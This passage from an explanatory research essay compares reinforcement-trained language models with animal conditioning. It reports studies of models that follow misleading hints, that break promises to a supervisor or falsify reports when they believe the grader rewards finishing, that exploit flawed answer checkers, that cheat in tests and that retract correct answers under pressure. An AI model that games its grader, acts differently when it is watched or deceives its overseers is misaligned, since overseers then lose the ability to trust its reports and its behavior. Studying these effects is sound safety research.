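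The habit's later growth is a better match, because it happens while the model is earning reward. In two families of open models, Tulu-3 and OLMo-2, Gupta and colleagues compared DPO checkpoints with the final checkpoints that developers had trained from them by reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. The cue's effect on the probability of the wrong option grew in 12 of 13 paired tests, and 11 of the increases were statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. The effect did not change in the 70-billion-parameter Tulu-3, but reinforcement learning had altered that model's weights only 1/45 as much as those of the 8-billion-parameter version.

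To locate the change, the researchers ran each checkpoint with the attention patterns of its counterpart in six middle layers. When the cue was a suggested answer, this moved its effect 61% to 73% of the way to the counterpart's level. In Tulu-3, the swap failed a test the researchers had set in advance, because some random sets of layers worked about as well. They later found that those sets included a layer with one of the important heads, and that new random sets without that layer had little effect.

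The response to cues grew while models were being rewarded, even though following a wrong cue cannot itself produce the correct answer, which is reminiscent of autoshaping. A less interesting possibility is that relying more on the prompt helps models on many training tasks, so reward strengthened that skill and made them more responsive to misleading hints as a side effect. The experiments do not distinguish between these explanations. They also do not show that any model encountered misleading hints during reinforcement learning and lost reward by following them, as an omission schedule would require. The growth is also not inevitable, since Meta's own chat model, built on the same base as the 8-billion-parameter Tulu-3, was considerably less susceptible to cues.

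### An arbitrary word that starts the reasoning

Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) make the comparison with Pavlov in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*. Their cues are the first few characters of the model's answer. When they made the base model Olmo-3-7B begin its answer with a period, a blank line and the word "Okay", its accuracy on a set of math problems rose from 42% to 78%, slightly above the 75% scored by a version trained with reinforcement learning.

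"Okay" works because of what followed it in the training text, where it opened 83% of the artificial examples of step-by-step reasoning. Wang and colleagues retrained the model on a smaller sample of that text after replacing "okay" with "chicken" throughout. When answers started with "Chicken", this model was 37% accurate, compared with 2% for a model trained on the unedited sample. Like Pavlov's bell, the word had no natural connection with what it came to trigger. The model still used "chicken" to mean the bird in other contexts.

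Reinforcement learning raised the probability of the original opening from 14% to 65%. *Echo Chamber* (Zhao, Meterez and colleagues, 2025) similarly describes reinforcement learning as amplifying behavior from pretraining. This amplification makes sense as instrumental learning, since answers that begin this way are more often correct and so earn more reward. However, inserting the same word, "Okay", at the start of the third to sixth paragraph of an answer reduced accuracy to between 23% and 30%, compared with 38% without the insertion. Because the researchers inserted the word, this result does not show a model choosing a cue that lowers its accuracy.

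### Following what the grader rewards

Developers also worry about models that are too sensitive to reward. Højmark and colleagues call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader (the process that scores its answers) and adjusts its behavior to what it believes the grader rewards. Such a model can be hard to recognize because it behaves as its developers want whenever the grader rewards that behavior.

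Reading a model's reasoning does not settle whether cues override payoffs. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes reasoning that keeps returning to what someone would want the model to think they want, and that can be interpreted in almost any way. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) instead changed what a model believed about its grader and measured whether its behavior changed too.

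They did so by fine-tuning it on invented memos, articles and textbooks. One copy of the model learned that the grader prefers list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in Python, while users prefer ordinary loops. Another copy learned the reverse. If each copy writes code in the style it was taught the grader prefers, it is following the grader's preference over the users'. Teaching only the grader's preference would not show this, because a model might infer that users share that preference and adopt the style to please them.

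The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), measures the gap in log-odds, so that a change from 90% to 99% does not look trivial just because the rate was already high:

gap = ln(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) − ln(p₂ / (1 − p₂))

Here p₁ is how often a copy uses a style when it believes the grader prefers it, and p₂ is how often the other copy uses that style when it believes the grader prefers the opposite. To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of another model: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please the developer's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right target for all three. On three further tests, the version trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader, which the researchers attributed to weak training.

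They then tested four checkpoints from an OpenAI o3 training run that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in the grader's favor grew as reinforcement learning went on, while the gaps between other authorities changed much less. The trend was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the others.

The most striking result came from a test of honesty in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could then finish its task only by using it. For this test, the documents described either a grader that rewarded finishing at any cost and leadership that demanded honesty, or the reverse.

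| Checkpoint | Broke its promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke its promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.75 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint broke its promise at close to the higher rate before it had seen any documents, so learning that the grader rewards finishing did not make it dishonest. Learning that the grader rewards honesty made it mostly keep its promise. A second test, in which finishing required falsifying a report, showed a similar difference between the checkpoints.

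This is bad news for developers, because good behavior that depends on what the model thinks is being graded may disappear when the grading stops. But it counts against the analogy to the pigeon, because the late checkpoint changes its behavior when it learns that the payoff has changed. It is therefore following the contingency, or at least its beliefs about the contingency, more closely than the early checkpoint does.

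The design also helps separate the effect of a cue from that of a payoff. Both copies had read about a grader equally often, and only the behavior it supposedly rewarded differed, so a habit triggered by the mere idea of a grader would have affected both alike. But the models learned about the payoff by reading, and they received no reward during the tests. The experiment therefore shows that behavior follows a described rule. It does not show how quickly behavior would change after actual losses.

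Qi and colleagues at Anthropic ran a more ambiguous experiment, described in Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*. They deliberately trained a version of Claude in flawed environments that encouraged cheating. The model cheated readily on graded tasks but still refused harmful requests from ordinary users. When the researchers said that a harmful request would be graded, and made a grader clearly visible, it sometimes complied. It may have inferred that complying would earn reward, or signs of grading may simply have become a cue for the behavior that accompanied them in training. Keeping the grader visible while changing what it rewards would help distinguish these explanations.

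Mistaken beliefs about what is rewarded complicate the question further. In one example from the o3 run, a user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of data described a grader that rewarded even ones, and the model answered 4. If no such grader existed, the model gained nothing by disobeying the user. Højmark and colleagues expect continued training to reduce errors about what graders reward, which is the corrective process that Byrnes describes.

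It is too early to assume that the growth of reward-seeking is a general pattern. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not find the effect.

One possible reason models differ is how varied their training was. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) presents a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make some traits more common during reinforcement learning. Variety could add to the pressure towards reward-seeking because, as Højmark and colleagues point out, tracking what the grader prefers scores well in many environments. For example, if developers spread 10,000 updates evenly over 10 environments, a trick that works in only one of them is practiced in about 1,000 updates. With 1,000 environments,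 that falls to about 10. Working out what the grader rewards is useful in every environment, so it can be practiced in all 10,000 updates. *Physics of RL* includes a toy model of this kind of transfer, in which reasoning about the grader in one environment affects how often it appears in others.

If this reasoning is right, varied training makes narrow habits weaker relative to the pursuit of reward. Misbehavior like the pigeon's would then become less likely, but the risk that concerns Højmark and colleagues would increase. A cue that appears in nearly every environment would be an exception, because the model would also practice the habit attached to it throughout training.

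### Telling, showing and retraining

A pigeon can learn that pecking prevents it from getting grain only by pecking and missing the grain. A language model can also read that a response is no longer rewarded, get feedback during a conversation, or go through more training. Only training normally changes its weights, so if the model keeps giving the response, that means something different in each case.

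Telling a model that a cue is worthless does not always stop the model from following it. Gupta and colleagues gave Gemma-2-2b, a small model, a hint from a user who began "I know nothing about this topic and I'm almost certainly wrong". The model still chose the suggested option on 71% of 80 questions, compared with 14% when there was no hint. Of their results, this probably comes closest to a cue overriding what the model has been told about it. However, the user disclaimed the hint but did not tell the model to ignore it, and the model lost no reward by following it.

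It is also hard to remove the bad effect of hints without losing the good one. Reducing attention to the hint "I think the answer is X" to a tenth of its normal level removed 75% of the extra switching, but it also removed 76% of the improvement from correct hints.

Letting the model reason before answering helped more, at least when the question contained all the information it needed. Reasoning cut Tulu-3-8B's rate of switching from 84% to 10% on arithmetic problems, but only from 92% to 64% on general knowledge questions. This recalls Dayan and colleagues' suggestion that planning helps animals resist Pavlovian responses, although reasoning may have helped less on knowledge questions just because there is nothing to calculate.

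Models can also take shortcuts that nobody asked for. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes coding problems with 26 kinds of flaw in the programs that check the answers. After fine-tuning on examples of exploiting such flaws, models from the GPT-OSS family exploited new flaws more often, whether or not the prompt asked them to. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026), models that had to state a logical rule instead listed the right label for each example, because the checker tested only the labels. In both cases the shortcut satisfied the checker, so these models were following their reward. To test whether the shortcuts persist once they stop earning reward, researchers would have to repair the checkers.

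Feedback within a conversation reaches the model as text, so it can act as another cue. When a user challenged a correct answer, Llama-3.1-8B retracted it 37% of the time and Gemma-2-2b 36%. Replacing the outputs of the heads that respond to hints reversed 75% of these retractions in Gemma and 44% in Llama. Such a model would appear to learn quickly if every complaint in a conversation were justified. To show that it was responding to a loss, an experimenter would need to include some unjustified complaints and check that the model kept its answer. A model could also fail to respond to a real loss, as DeepMind's sphere-visiting agent did when it kept following its unreliable partner.

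Further training is the fairest comparison with an omission schedule, because the model can then learn from each lost reward. With GRPO, however, a losing habit could survive, because the model learns only from differences in reward between answers in the same group. Suppose a shortcut that was once rewarded now always gets zero and every other answer gets 1. If all eight answers in a group use the shortcut, they all get zero, so none is better than average and the reward doesn't change the model.

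| Share of answers that use the shortcut | Groups of eight in which every answer uses it |
|---|---|
| 65% | 3% |
| 90% | 43% |
| 99% | 92% |
| 99.9% | 99.2% |

After Wang and colleagues' training, 65% of answers began with the reasoning cue. At that rate, nearly every group would contain a better alternative, and the habit should fade quickly. At 99.9%, the model would go through about 125 groups, or 1,000 losing answers, before it happened to produce a better one. This would look much like the pigeon's persistence, but the model would hardly ever have tried anything else. Experimenters could tell an ordinary habit from Pavlovian misbehavior by making the model produce some answers without the shortcut, since only the ordinary habit should then weaken.

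Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI used reinforcement learning to encourage traits such as truthfulness and fairness in realistic situations. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models*, later fine-tuning on harmful material eroded these traits less than it would have otherwise, but the model still followed helpful instructions as readily as before. This suggests that a model can resist retraining without being generally inflexible. However, the developers wanted the traits that lasted, and the harmful fine-tuning did not introduce a rule cancelling a reward the model had learned to expect.

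Current models differ in how often they take shortcuts. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports tests by the security company Gray Swan in 25 scenarios that offered a chance to cheat. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 4.1%, while several other companies' models cheated at least 10% of the time. The tests compare finished models, so they cannot show how long a shortcut lasts once it starts to lose reward. Højmark and colleagues also warn that training against a bad habit may only teach a model where graders penalize it. The model might then drop the habit in training and resume it elsewhere, which would again be sensitivity to the payoff rather than a failure to learn it.

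### Acting and waiting

Psychologists can measure Pavlovian bias in people more directly with a go/no-go task, in which a person sees a symbol and then either presses a button or does nothing. Some symbols signal a possible win and others a possible loss, and for each kind the right choice is sometimes to press and sometimes to do nothing. If a symbol that signals a possible win makes people more likely to press, they should find it harder to win by doing nothing than by pressing, and Guitart-Masip and colleagues found that they do.

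Dayan and colleagues' equation suggests the pattern to look for. The table extends the equation to losses, so that a negative value pushes the agent towards waiting. It shows the rate of correct choices once learning has settled, with μ = 5 as before.

| Task | No Pavlovian weight | Pavlovian weight of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Press to win | 99% | 99% |
| Wait to win | 99% | 80% |
| Press to avoid a loss | 99% | 95% |
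| Wait to avoid a loss | 99% | 96% |

The bias shows up mainly when the agent has to wait to win, which is a form of omission schedule. It affects losses less because an agent that successfully avoids them stops expecting them, so the symbol loses its negative value.

For a language model, pressing could mean calling a tool and waiting could mean ending its turn without calling it. A model that calls its tool too often is not necessarily showing a Pavlovian bias, since its training may have favored action in general. A Pavlovian bias would make the advantage of acting over waiting larger for wins than for losses. In the table, that difference is about 20 percentage points with the Pavlovian weight and zero without it. Experimenters should run the task once with feedback in the conversation and once with updates to the model's weights, because the results could easily differ.

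Researchers would also have to disguise the go/no-go task. Language models learn from text that includes psychology papers, so a model that recognized the task might reproduce the human pattern from those papers. New symbols, an unfamiliar story and payoffs that change partway through would make that less likely. Højmark and colleagues met a similar problem when they considered stating a grader's preferences in the prompt, because a capable model may recognize the test and give the answer the tester seems to want.
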